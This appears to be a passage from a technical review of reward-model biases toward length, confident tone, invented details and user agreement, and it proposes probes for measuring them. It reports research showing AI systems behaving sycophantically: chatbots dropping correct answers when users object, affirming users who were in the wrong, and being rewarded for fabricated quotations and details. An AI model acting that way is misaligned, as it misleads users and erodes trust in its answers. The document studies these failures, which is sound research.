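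Some of the drop may not be due to length, because the verbose version differs in other ways that could lower its score. The rewriting prompt asks for more explanation, so the verbose version holds correctness fixed but not content. It is also the only one of the three versions that was rewritten, and in *reWordBench* paraphrasing alone lowered the accuracy of several reward models by 14 to 16 points. Correctness was checked before the rewriting, so the 8-billion-parameter model that rewrote the answers may have introduced errors.

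A second result from Fein and colleagues suggests that the penalty is small at ordinary lengths. They had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write 64 solutions to each maths question and measured the correlation between score and length among them. For the four newer reward models, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.03, practically zero. The penalty may therefore apply mainly to unusually long answers, or to the rewriter's style.

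### How training against length bias can overshoot

Skywork and AllenAI both curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think such efforts can create the opposite bias. Their results fit this explanation, but their panel has no version of either model trained without the curation, so they couldn't test it directly. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier fixes for length bias made reward models less accurate because the fixes ignored the legitimate influence of length on people's preferences.

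The simplest fix is to subtract a fixed penalty for each word, but this penalises useful words as much as useless ones. *CoLD* (2025), a method for reward models that score each step of a maths solution, combines a length penalty of this kind with a learned estimate of how much of the score comes from wordy phrasing. Suppose a reward model scores correct solutions 1.2 points above incorrect ones, and a developer subtracts 0.005 points per word (the penalty and the scores are invented). With the average lengths from the maths experiment, the concise correct answer beats the incorrect one by about 1.27 points. The verbose correct answer is 293 words longer than the incorrect one, so it loses 1.47 points relative to it and ends up 0.27 behind.

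Rewards for brevity have a similar problem when they ignore correctness. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared training reasoning models with a bonus for all short answers and with a bonus only for short answers that were correct. Restricting the bonus to correct answers produced higher accuracy and, less obviously, shorter answers. The paper attributes this to the unrestricted bonus giving similar rewards to short wrong answers and long right ones, which muddles the training signal for the policy.

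A length correction that works on average can still reverse the bias within individual prompts. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects a finished reward model by estimating the average score of answers of similar length and subtracting it. This raised performance on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Fein and colleagues compared it with their own method, which removes a length direction from the model's activations. Across all AlpacaEval prompts pooled together, the calibration cut the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the correlation for the three Skywork models went from mildly positive (0.07 to 0.13) to negative (−0.07 to −0.23). The calibration had also removed differences between prompts, so it overcorrected.

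Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to avoid overcorrecting by changing the training data. They start from a pair in which the longer answer $A$ beat the shorter answer $B$, and have GPT-4o-mini write versions with the same content at a different length. If a shortened $A'$, now about as long as $B$, loses to $B$, they conclude that length decided the original preference. They count a pair as biased when more than half of these length changes reverse the reward model's preference, which happened in 47.4% of 49,861 pairs. Some of the reversals may be due to rewording, since the test doesn't include a rewrite at the original length.

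The biased pairs provide two kinds of training examples. In one, $B$ beats $A'$, so the new label contradicts the old one. In the other, $A$ beats an equally long version of itself with worse content. Both kinds compare answers of similar length, so length alone can't explain which one wins. The final training set had about 412,000 examples.

The main test used votes from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. The original reward model scored the shorter answer higher in only 24.9% of these cases, compared with 49.3% after full retraining. Training only a small set of added weights made almost no difference (24.8%).

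The retrained model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, up from 48.6%, but each item is a choice between two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. Kim and colleagues describe the new scores as more balanced across categories. Guessing would also produce balanced scores, so the model may be guessing rather than unbiased.

The retrained reward model looked better when it was used to train a policy. That policy wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained on the original model and still won more often against a fixed opponent (32.6% versus 28.5%). When win rates were statistically adjusted for length, the gap widened to 37.2% versus 19.0%. Brevity alone probably doesn't explain this, because a policy trained with ODIN, an earlier method that separates content from style inside the reward model, wrote equally short answers and won only 11.3%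 of the time. The retrained model's scores seem to contain useful information that RewardBench did not measure.

The method could still overcorrect and bias the reward model toward short answers. Kim and colleagues selected only pairs in which the longer answer had won, so they never corrected a case where an answer won because it was short. And if the raters had preferred $A$ for its extra information, and GPT-4o-mini lost some of it in shortening, the new label trains the reward model to treat the more informative answer as worse. A classifier checked that the shortened versions kept the content, but it rejected fewer than 1% of them, so either the rewrites were excellent or the check was lenient. The Chatbot Arena test can't detect overcorrection, because a model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. Detecting it would require a companion set in which people preferred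 the longer answer.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a successful bias correction and an overcorrection can produce identical scores on any fixed set of answers, so ordinary benchmark scores are not enough to tell them apart. They reviewed 30 published works on removing biases and found none that reported enough evidence to do so.

### Questions with no correct length

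A maths answer can be right or wrong at any length, but for most requests to a chatbot, deciding how much to include is part of the task. The best answer to a question about back pain may be two sentences for someone at work and a full page for someone preparing to see a doctor.

Human raters don't consistently prefer longer or shorter answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the lengthened answer in only 33.7% of pairs. In Hu and colleagues' study, raters preferred detailed answers to GPT-4's ordinary ones 61.6% of the time and concise answers to ordinary ones 10.8% of the time, although the ordinary answers already averaged 363 words. The two studies used different prompts and lengthened answers in different ways, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Preferences also varied within Hu and colleagues' study. When the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive,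 human voters picked a short answer over one of more than 575 words, while GPT-4 picked the long one.

One way to control for length is to compare answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues built reference answers in five length bands, from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words, and matched each answer to a reference in its own band. People had chosen the concise answers 10.8% of the time against ordinary references, but chose them 29.6% of the time against the matched ones. AlpacaEval's statistical correction for length had put the figure at 35.2%. That correction estimates what would happen if both answers were equally long, so the fairer comparison is with 29.6%, which is fairly close. Hu and colleagues instead compare 35.2% with 10.8% and count the difference as a failure of the correction.

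Comparing answers of equal length shows which one uses that length better, but not how long the answer should be, which a policy in training has to determine every time it writes. For open-ended questions, a tester can be sure that a score is wrong only in extreme cases, such as when it rises because an answer is repeated three times or because a warning the user needs is deleted. Between those extremes, a score difference is worth reporting, but calling it a bias requires human votes on the same pairs.

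### What a length probe needs

Fein and colleagues lengthened only the correct answers. This test can detect a bias against long answers, but a model biased toward them scores well on it. DeBERTa, which performs at chance when lengths are similar, has the highest accuracy of the five models on verbose correct answers. Lengthening the wrong answers would reveal its bias toward length.

A probe that can detect both signs needs right and wrong answers, each in a padded, an original and a compressed version. The most useful comparisons are these:

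| Right answer | Wrong answer | What it means if the wrong answer wins much more often than at equal, ordinary lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | Original | The penalty for length outweighs correctness |
| Original | Padded | The reward for length outweighs correctness |
| Original | Compressed | The reward for brevity outweighs correctness, even without filler |
| Padded | Padded | The reward model judges correctness less well in long answers |

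Comparing two padded answers would help explain the AllenAI model's 25-point drop. If the model still picked the right answer about 81% of the time when both were verbose, the drop would come from a penalty for length (or for the rewriter's style). If its accuracy fell to 56% here too, the model would be worse at checking long solutions, and a length correction wouldn't fix that.

The compressed answers matter because a padded answer may deserve a slightly lower score. If an original correct answer scores below a compressed wrong one, added filler cannot justify the result.

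Padding should make an answer longer without adding information. Kim and colleagues' edits are a good starting point. They pad answers by inserting filler, using redundant phrases and repeating sentences, and shorten them by reversing these edits. Extra explanation belongs in a separate version so that the tester can measure the effect of information separately. After each rewrite, the tester should check that a right answer is still right and that a wrong one still has its original mistake. It is also worth trying more than one amount of padding, since the newer models showed almost no link between score and length among ordinary maths solutions but lost up to 25 points when the correct solution was nearly three times as long.

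## Confident tone

Filler adds nothing to an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Confidence is different, because "I'm certain" helps the reader of a correct answer and misleads the reader of an incorrect one. A test for a confidence bias therefore has to take account of which answers are correct. It also needs a more precise term than "confidence", which can mean at least four things. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia:

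- An assertive style uses emphatic wording, as in "The capital is, without question, Canberra."
- An answer without hedging simply leaves out any expression of doubt: "The capital is Canberra." A hedged version would be "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the capital is Canberra."
- A stated confidence level is an explicit rating on a scale set by the prompt, such as "Canberra. Confidence: 9."
- Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over many answers. If a model rates 100 of its answers 9 out of 10, about 90 of them should be correct.

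*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measures calibration with a standard statistic, expected calibration error. It groups answers by stated confidence, takes the difference between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. If 60 of the 100 answers with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10 are correct, that group's error is 0.3.

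A reward model can be biased on one of these but not the others. For example, it might deduct points for doubt but add none for emphasis.

### An ordering for right, wrong, hedged and direct answers

Fein and colleagues propose a standard for hedging. Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ an added expression of uncertainty. An unbiased reward model should then give scores in this order:

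$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I).$$

The direct correct answer should score highest and the direct wrong answer lowest, with the hedged versions in between. Ties are allowed, so a reward model that ignores hedging can still meet this standard.

Should a correct answer lose anything for a hedge? The reader gets the right answer either way, and if the policy really was likely to be wrong, the hedge was honest. But a policy trained on these scores needs a reason not to hedge every time. Let $a = r(C) - r(C+U)$ be the cost of hedging a correct answer and $b = r(I+U) - r(I)$ the benefit of hedging a wrong one. For a policy that is right with probability $q$, hedging changes the expected score by

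$$(1-q)\,b - q\,a,$$

which is positive when $q < b/(a+b)$. If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.3 (invented numbers), hedging pays whenever the policy has less than a 75% chance of being right. If $a$ is zero, hedging pays whenever there is any chance of error, so the policy learns to open nearly every answer with an expression of doubt, which tells the reader nothing. A correct answer should therefore lose a little for a hedge, but not so much that it falls below a wrong one. If $b$ is negative and $a$ positive, hedging never pays, however likely the policy is to be wrong.

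The ordering assumes that the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it can't, and that answers of a certain kind are right only 30% of the time. A doubtful tone is then appropriate for all of them, so a sensible reward model would score the hedged version of a correct answer above the direct version, which violates the ordering but isn't a bias.

Fein and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the ordering to a reward model "with capability on a task". They also split some of their results by whether the reward model ranks the answers correctly when none contains a hedge. The split is reasonable, although a lucky guess counts as a correct ranking.

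The ordering also doesn't fit questions whose correct answer includes uncertainty. For example, "Trials of this drug have had mixed results" describes the evidence, not the speaker's confidence. An answer that omits the mixed results is less accurate and shouldn't score higher for being direct.

### Hedged answers to questions with known answers

To test the ordering, Fein and colleagues put each answer into two templates: "The answer is ..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". They ran the comparison on their five reward models and four question sets. The percentages below are the lowest and highest across the four sets:

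| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong answer | Prefers hedged correct answer to direct wrong answer | Average accuracy lost when the correct answer has a hedge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 27–39% | 32–46% | 9.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 2–10% | 24–32% | 30.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 3–24% | 47–63% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 6–63% | 35–78% | 22.6 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 1–10% | 27–67% | 27.1 |

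Overall, every model preferred wrong answers without a hedge to the same answers with one, the opposite of the required ordering. On one question set, PlausibleQA, however, the AllenAI model preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The paper's main text writes this as "22.6%", but the figures for individual models are in points. A simple average over models and question sets gives an accuracy of about 44% with hedged correct answers. Adding the lost points back gives about 66% with direct ones, so the models lost roughly a third of their accuracy. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the reward model chose the direct wrong answer over the hedged correct one more often than not.

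One simple explanation is that the models deduct a roughly fixed number of points for the hedge. If the deduction is 1.2 points, a correct answer that was 2 points ahead of the wrong one still scores higher, but one that was 0.8 ahead now scores lower. The fall in accuracy is then the share of questions on which the correct answer's lead was smaller than the deduction. A model that scores correct answers far above wrong ones could therefore deduct more for hedging than another model and still lose less accuracy.

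DeBERTa's loss of 9.4 points is the smallest, but its accuracy on direct answers was only about 50%, so it had little accuracy to lose. It still preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged one 61 to 73% of the time.

#### Does the penalty depend on what the scorer can tell?

When the three Skywork models ranked the direct answers correctly, they preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged version 91 to 100% of the time, which the ordering permits. When they ranked the answers incorrectly, they still preferred the direct version 79 to 100% of the time, although their own scores implied that the correct answer was poor and a hedge should therefore have helped it. On the maths questions, they preferred the direct version more than 99% of the time whether or not they had ranked the answers correctly. These models seem to penalise doubt almost regardless of whether it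 is warranted.

The AllenAI model behaved differently on PlausibleQA. It preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 23.5% of the time when it hadn't. This is close to what a well-calibrated scorer would do, and it shows that a scalar reward model can respond to hedging selectively. On BigBench, however, the same model preferred the direct version in both cases, 98.4% and 90.5% of the time respectively.

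#### Limits of a single template

The hedge adds seven words to a very short answer and changes the sentence to the first person. Either change could lower the score even if the reward model does not penalize doubt. A neutral opening of similar length, such as "Having read the question through, I find that", would control for both.

The templates also compare doubt with a plain statement, so they can reveal a penalty for hedging but not a bonus for an assertive style. Testing for a bonus would take a third version, such as "I'm absolutely certain that the answer is ...". If this scored about the same as the plain statement, the bias would be against doubt only.

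The models may respond to doubt itself and not just to this one sentence. When Fein and colleagues removed a hedging direction from the models' activations, the changes in ranking on a general benchmark tended to favour answers that GPT-5.1 rated as more uncertain.

### Confidence ratings added to an answer

Researchers can use confidence ratings to vary confidence without changing the wording of the answer. Leng and colleagues turned to these ratings after finding that language models trained with human feedback mostly rated their own answers near the top of the scale, though the same models had given a wider spread of ratings before that training. They suspected that reward models were the cause.

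The experiment used prompts and answer pairs from RewardBench, with an added instruction in the prompt asking for an answer followed by a confidence rating from 0 to 10. Each answer was then given a random rating, from 0 to 3 for low confidence or from 7 to 10 for high. The main test covered ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained directly on preference comparisons. Tulu-2-DPO-7B's implicit score for an answer depends on how much that training raised the answer's probability.

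The experiment had four conditions:

| Condition | What the scorer compares | What a preference for high confidence would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | The original chosen and rejected answers | Not applicable |
| Chosen answer only | The chosen answer with a high rating and with a low one | Reasonable, if the answer is good |
| Rejected answer only | The rejected answer with a high rating and with a low one | A bias, if the answer is bad |
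| Ratings reversed | The chosen answer with a low rating and the rejected one with a high rating | Confidence outweighs quality |

Without ratings, both scorers usually gave the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one. When the same answer appeared with two different ratings, they consistently gave the version with the high rating a higher score, even for rejected answers. When the rejected answer had the high rating and the chosen answer had the low one, the rejected answer scored higher much more often than it had without ratings.

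The reversed condition is slightly harder to interpret than the others because it differs from the original benchmark in both the prompt and the ratings. The new instruction may therefore account for some of the change. Giving both answers the same rating would isolate the instruction's effect. The comparisons of an answer with itself don't have this problem, because both sides include the instruction.

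A more serious difficulty is that a rejected answer isn't necessarily wrong. One rejected answer explains how to detail a car by washing and waxing the outside, vacuuming the inside, cleaning the upholstery and so on. It seems sensible, and a high confidence rating on it would not be an obvious mistake. Leng and colleagues recognise this difficulty elsewhere. When they built data for retraining reward models to match ratings to quality, they removed pairs that differed only slightly in quality, where the dataset allowed it. In maths, for example, a chosen and a rejected solution may reach the same result by different routes, and training the model to prefer a low rating on the rejected one would be misleading.

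#### Low, medium and high

Fein and colleagues adapted the experiment to questions with known answers. They replaced the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favoured particular numbers on the scale.

For each question, they recorded whether the reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then attached each of the three labels to the correct answer and recorded which label scored highest. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the preferred label and whether the model had picked the correct answer. A correlation of 1 would mean the two matched perfectly, and 0 would mean the label gave no information.

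The correlation was 0.350 for Skywork's Llama model, 0.271 for AllenAI's, 0.182 for Skywork's larger Qwen model, 0.068 for the smaller one, and 0.001 for DeBERTa. The 95% margins were below ±0.01, so the differences between models are not just noise. Even the best correlation is fairly weak.

A correlation doesn't reveal whether a scorer favours high confidence too often, though. Here are two imaginary scorers that use only the labels "low" and "high", and that each pick the correct answer half the time:

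| | Prefers "high" when it picked the correct answer | Prefers "high" when it didn't | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 95% | 70% | 0.33 |
| Scorer B | 65% | 32% | 0.33 |

Scorer A and Scorer B have the same correlations, but only Scorer A is heavily biased towards high confidence. A report on a reward model should therefore include the percentages as well as the correlations.

Because the confidence labels are attached to correct answers, "high" is never false. The correlation therefore measures only whether the scorer's preferred label reflects its own success in identifying the correct answer. Testing whether the scorer rewards false confidence would require putting the same labels on wrong answers.

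Tests of hedging and stated confidence can give quite different impressions of the same reward model, so a tester who ran only one would miss the difference. Skywork's Llama model had the highest correlation of the five, but it also lost 27.1 points of accuracy when the correct answer contained a hedge. Its preferences for explicit confidence labels partly depend on what it can detect about an answer, but its reaction to ordinary words of doubt barely does.

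### Invented details about events that never happened

Specific details can also make a false answer seem more authoritative. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B (the Skywork Llama model above) rewards such details even when they are made up.

The prompts asked about plausible events that hadn't happened, such as an unannounced change to a video game. For these prompts, the automated search produced two suspicious features: claiming to have run a search and reporting the results, and quoting a named official or agency without a source. The researchers suspected a more general pattern, so they wrote a broader feature by hand before seeing the test results. This feature was the use of specific, subtly false details that were "not overtly wrong".

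Adding these details produced the 2.52-point gain mentioned earlier, about six times the effect of triple spaces on prompts about politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, preferred the version with invented details only 15.6% of the time (95% interval 13.2 to 18.4%). The feature easily meets both conditions for a bias. Wang and colleagues speculate that preferences like this one may help explain why language models become more convincing during RLHF. They tested only Skywork's V2 series.

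A preference for concrete details in answers about fictitious events is arguably a confidence bias. The honest answer to a question about such an event is usually some form of "I can't verify that", which admits ignorance. Concrete details make an answer seem better informed, and a reward model that penalises doubt may reward anything that makes doubt less prominent.

The rewriting instructions, however, included the usual demand for the same style, tone and length, and also prohibited turning a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal. If the rewriters complied, they mainly changed what the answer claimed. For example, in one of the printed pairs for the related feature, quotations from officials, the original answer says it can't verify whether a patch to the game *Elden Ring* allowed play between different systems. The rewrite keeps that admission but adds false evidence, an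 invented statement from the game's developer.

A third possibility is that the reward model rewards specific details in general, because accurate ones usually improve an answer, and can't detect that these are false. The judge's low win rate suggests that a stronger model could often detect the false details, but an 8-billion-parameter reward model may not be able to. The cause would then be a lack of knowledge, and changing how the model responds to tone wouldn't fix it.

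A tester could separate these explanations by writing a direct and a hedged version of each answer, each with and without invented details. If the details raise the direct version's score about as much as the hedged version's, they have an effect that doesn't depend on tone. If they help only the hedged version, the model is probably rewarding them for offsetting the doubt. A second set of answers about real events, some with true details and others with false ones, would show whether the reward model can tell true details from false ones.

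Until someone runs that test, invented details should be listed as a separate bias. The hedging probes would not detect them, since both versions of an answer in those probes make the same factual claim. The remedy may also differ, because a reward model that stopped penalising "I'm not entirely sure" could still reward a made-up quotation right after it.

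## Agreement with the user

A scorer has an agreement bias if matching what the user said raises an answer's score more than the user's statement justifies. Testers can find padding or a hedge by reading the answer alone, but to find agreement they also need the prompt. For example, "The answer is 13" agrees with a user who suggested 13 but contradicts one who suggested 15.

### Agreement, sycophancy and validation

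Most research on this subject uses the word "sycophancy", which covers several things. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field, identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy, and notes that researchers don't check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

The word "sycophancy" usually describes what a chatbot writes. For example, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when its answer was challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Agreement bias is a property of a scorer, and it is only one possible cause of such behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed the behaviour through 13 checkpoints (saved versions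 of a model) from five model lineages. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every checkpoint after it. This result doesn't show how much of the behaviour comes from scorers, because post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and no reward model is needed.

Agreeing with a claim also differs from validating the person who makes it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's statement but still tells the user something pleasant. A test that checks only for agreement with stated claims would count it as disagreement.

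### When the user is probably right

A user's opinion is evidence, and a good scorer may sometimes give it weight. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the scorer's own information makes A 60% likely. The user says B, and users are right about such questions 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of B are now

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 2.7,$$

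which is a probability of about 73%. Scoring B higher is then the sensible choice. If the scorer's information had made A 95% likely, the same suggestion would raise B only to about 17%, and switching would be a mistake.

A tester rarely knows how reliable users are, so it is hard to say how much deference is too much. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only questions for which the reward model scores the correct answer highest when the prompt contains no suggestion. Deferring to the user is defensible if the reward model would have been wrong anyway, but much harder to defend if the user's wrong suggestion is what changes a correct ranking to an incorrect one.

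On the remaining questions, they measure regressive agreement, which means siding with a user who is wrong, and progressive agreement, which means siding with a user who is right. Both names come from earlier work on chatbots.

A scorer that guesses among four options will still pass the filter a quarter of the time. Requiring the correct answer to lead by a minimum margin would remove many of these lucky guesses. It would also show whether the scorer defers less when the lead is large, as it should under the Bayesian calculation. Chatbots often fail a similar test. Yao and colleagues found that most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones when the user's objection named an alternative.

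### One question through the test

An example question is "A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many are left?" The correct answer is 15, and the options also include 13, 17 and 33. The scores below are invented, but the procedure and the wording of the suggestion follow Fein and colleagues.

| Added to the question | Score of "The answer is 15." | Score of "The answer is 13." | Lead of the correct answer |
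|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 | 0.7 | +1.2 |
| "I think the answer is 13." | 1.1 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| "I think the answer is 15." | 2.8 | 0.1 | +2.7 |

With no suggestion, 15 scores higher than 13 (and, we assume, than 17 and 33), so the question passes the filter. After the wrong suggestion, 13 scores higher, which counts as one case of regressive agreement. After the correct suggestion, 15 scores higher, which counts as one case of progressive agreement.

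Only the prompt changes between rows, so a tester doesn't need a language model to rewrite the answers, and a rewriter's style can't affect the scores. Leads can be compared across rows, but raw scores can't, because the prompts differ.

These leads also give the strength of the bias. Let $c$ be the correct answer's lead from everything except agreement, and let $a$ be the advantage an answer gains by matching the suggestion. If $a$ is the same for both answers, then

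$$c + a = 2.7 \quad\text{and}\quad c - a = -0.5,$$

so $c = 1.1$ and $a = 1.6$. The wrong answer wins whenever $a$ is larger than $c$. A high rate of regressive agreement can therefore come from a large bonus for agreeing or from a weak grasp of which answer is correct. Reporting $a$ alongside the rate would show which it is.

### Two rates that need each other

Across the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, agreement with wrong suggestions ranged from about 24% to 63%. Agreement with correct suggestions ranged from about 60% to 99.6%. Three imaginary scorers show why a tester needs both rates:

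| Scorer | Agrees with wrong suggestions | Agrees with correct suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the user | 0% | 100% |
| Always sides with the user | 100% | 100% |
| Always contradicts the user | 0% | 0% |

The first scorer is the target, because the filter has already shown that it picks the correct answer without help. The second looks perfect if you see only the last column, and the third if you see only the middle one. This happens with real reward models too. The one that agreed with 99.6% of correct suggestions also agreed with 58% of wrong ones, so much of its apparent success may be plain agreement.

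The 60% at the bottom of the second range is strange. That reward model had ranked the correct answer first on every question in its test, yet it stopped doing so about 40% of the time after the user suggested that answer. Agreement bias would make it more likely to keep the answer first. A more likely explanation is that its rankings are fragile, so adding almost any sentence to the prompt would change many of them. The same model also agreed with wrong suggestions most often, 63% of the time, and some of those cases are probably due to the same fragility. To measure this, a tester could add a sentence that suggests no answer, such as "I've been thinking about this one", and count how often the ranking changes.

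Agreement with wrong suggestions also varied by subject. Averaged over the five reward models, it was about 60% on grade-school maths, 49% on BigBench, 37% on MMLU and 30% on PlausibleQA. The rate was highest on maths even though anyone can check the answers. One possible explanation is that the answers in this test are single sentences with no working, so a reward model has to do the arithmetic itself. It may then score the correct number only slightly higher than the wrong one, in which case even a modest bonus for agreement would reverse the ranking.

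Fein and colleagues also looked at questions that the filter removes, where the reward model was wrong without a suggestion. Adding a correct suggestion led it to the right answer between 19% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. (An appendix to the paper calls this rate "progressive" too.) Some agreement is therefore useful, and a developer who removed all of it would lose these gains. Fein and colleagues saw roughly this result when they tried to remove the bias with a linear correction.

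### Agreement in human preference data

Researchers suspected human feedback of encouraging sycophancy before anyone had looked closely at the data. Sharma and colleagues did so in 2023, and their paper is the usual historical source for agreement bias in reward models. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of a public preference dataset from Anthropic and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They then predicted the human choices from the features:

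$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred to answer 2}) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if the first answer has more of feature $i$, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much that feature influences the raters' choices. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap written as a weighted sum of features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

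Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the features that best predicted which response raters preferred, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward score gap of only 0.24. But a small bias in the data can still produce a large one in the reward model, as Singhal and colleagues found with length.

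#### Misconceptions that the user believes

Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The model scored three kinds of answer: a persuasive one that agreed with the user, a brief correction, and a correction with an explanation. It scored the agreeing answer higher than the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

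The 95% figure is weak evidence of a bias toward agreement, because the agreeing answer gave reasons and the brief correction gave none. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, with an explained correction, but the agreeing answer still had an advantage. It was the best of 4,096 attempts as judged by a related preference model, whereas the paper describes no such selection for the explained correction. This advantage was deliberate, since Sharma and colleagues say they wanted to know how well scorers resist a convincing falsehood.

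Lack of knowledge could also explain some of the errors. The "hardest" misconceptions were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, and a preference model from the same developer may have learned them as true too. The filter that Fein and colleagues added removes most such cases.

Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that ignorance only partly explains the preference model's sycophancy. They made a "non-sycophantic" version of the model by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledges the request. In best-of-N selection, this version consistently picked less sycophantic answers than the ordinary one. Both versions had the same weights, so the preference model must have contained some information about truthfulness that it wasn't fully using.

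For some kinds of sycophancy, the ordinary preference model selected more truthful answers than the policy gave by default, but it was a weak filter. When a policy told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, the preference model still picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. A perfect scorer would have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because some misconceptions drew no truthful answers.

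### Raters who are judging their own conduct

The human raters in the misconception test were crowd-workers without internet access, who compared two answers to another person's mistaken belief. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. People may judge differently when the answer is about their own beliefs.

In a 2026 article in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 chatbots with people on requests for personal advice, and reported that the chatbots affirmed the user's actions 49% more often. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, since the human rate on one of the datasets was 0%. That dataset contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the community had answered yes to all of them. The chatbots affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases.

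They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised them. Participants rated the affirming answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the source of those answers. Affirmed participants felt more certain they had been right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been affirmed.

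In the live chats, the affirming chatbot scored 0.46 points higher than the critical one on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.27 to 0.66). If the two groups were equal in size, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 for individual ratings. A random rating of the affirming chatbot would then be higher than a random rating of the critical one roughly 59% of the time. This is a rough estimate, and nobody in the experiment compared two answers side by side. As a signal for a reward model, though, this preference would be about as strong as the preference for longer answers in the datasets that produced length bias.

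Cheng and colleagues tested people rather than reward models, so their study shows that a reward model could learn this preference from accurate labels, but not that any has. If users rate answers about their own behaviour, a reward model that predicts those ratings perfectly will favour validation. Collecting more labels from the same people would reduce random error but not this bias. Testing on held-out ratings won't reveal the bias either, because every validating answer the model picks will count as correct. Even the miscalibration measure from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* would be 0% if these users supplied the human votes. This kind of feedback already reaches training. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, OpenAI admitted to relying too heavily on short-term user feedback after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

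Whether the learned preference is a bias depends on the standard, as it does with raters who like an assertive tone. If the standard is what helps users, the letters suggest that the preference is a fault, at least for the imagined dilemmas, where the community had judged the person to be in the wrong. The live chats are less clear because the community never judged those disputes, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

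The experiments also lacked a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation only with disapproval because they found that readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Participants may have disliked being criticised more than they liked being affirmed, and the ratings can't separate the two effects.

A tester could extend the distinction between regressive and progressive agreement to advice of this kind. Posts whose author the forum judged to be in the wrong would replace wrong suggestions, and posts whose author it cleared would replace correct ones. The reward model would score an affirming and a critical reply to each post. If it preferred the affirming reply equally often in both sets, its preference would not depend on what the person had done. The forum's verdicts reflect its members' norms, so they are a weaker standard than a maths answer, but they don't depend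 on the person asking.

### Praise needs its own probes

A chatbot can flatter a user without agreeing, as in "That's a really thoughtful attempt, but 15 rolls are left." A reward model with no agreement bias could still score this reply above the same correction without the praise. The test by Fein and colleagues would not detect this preference, because its answers contain no praise.

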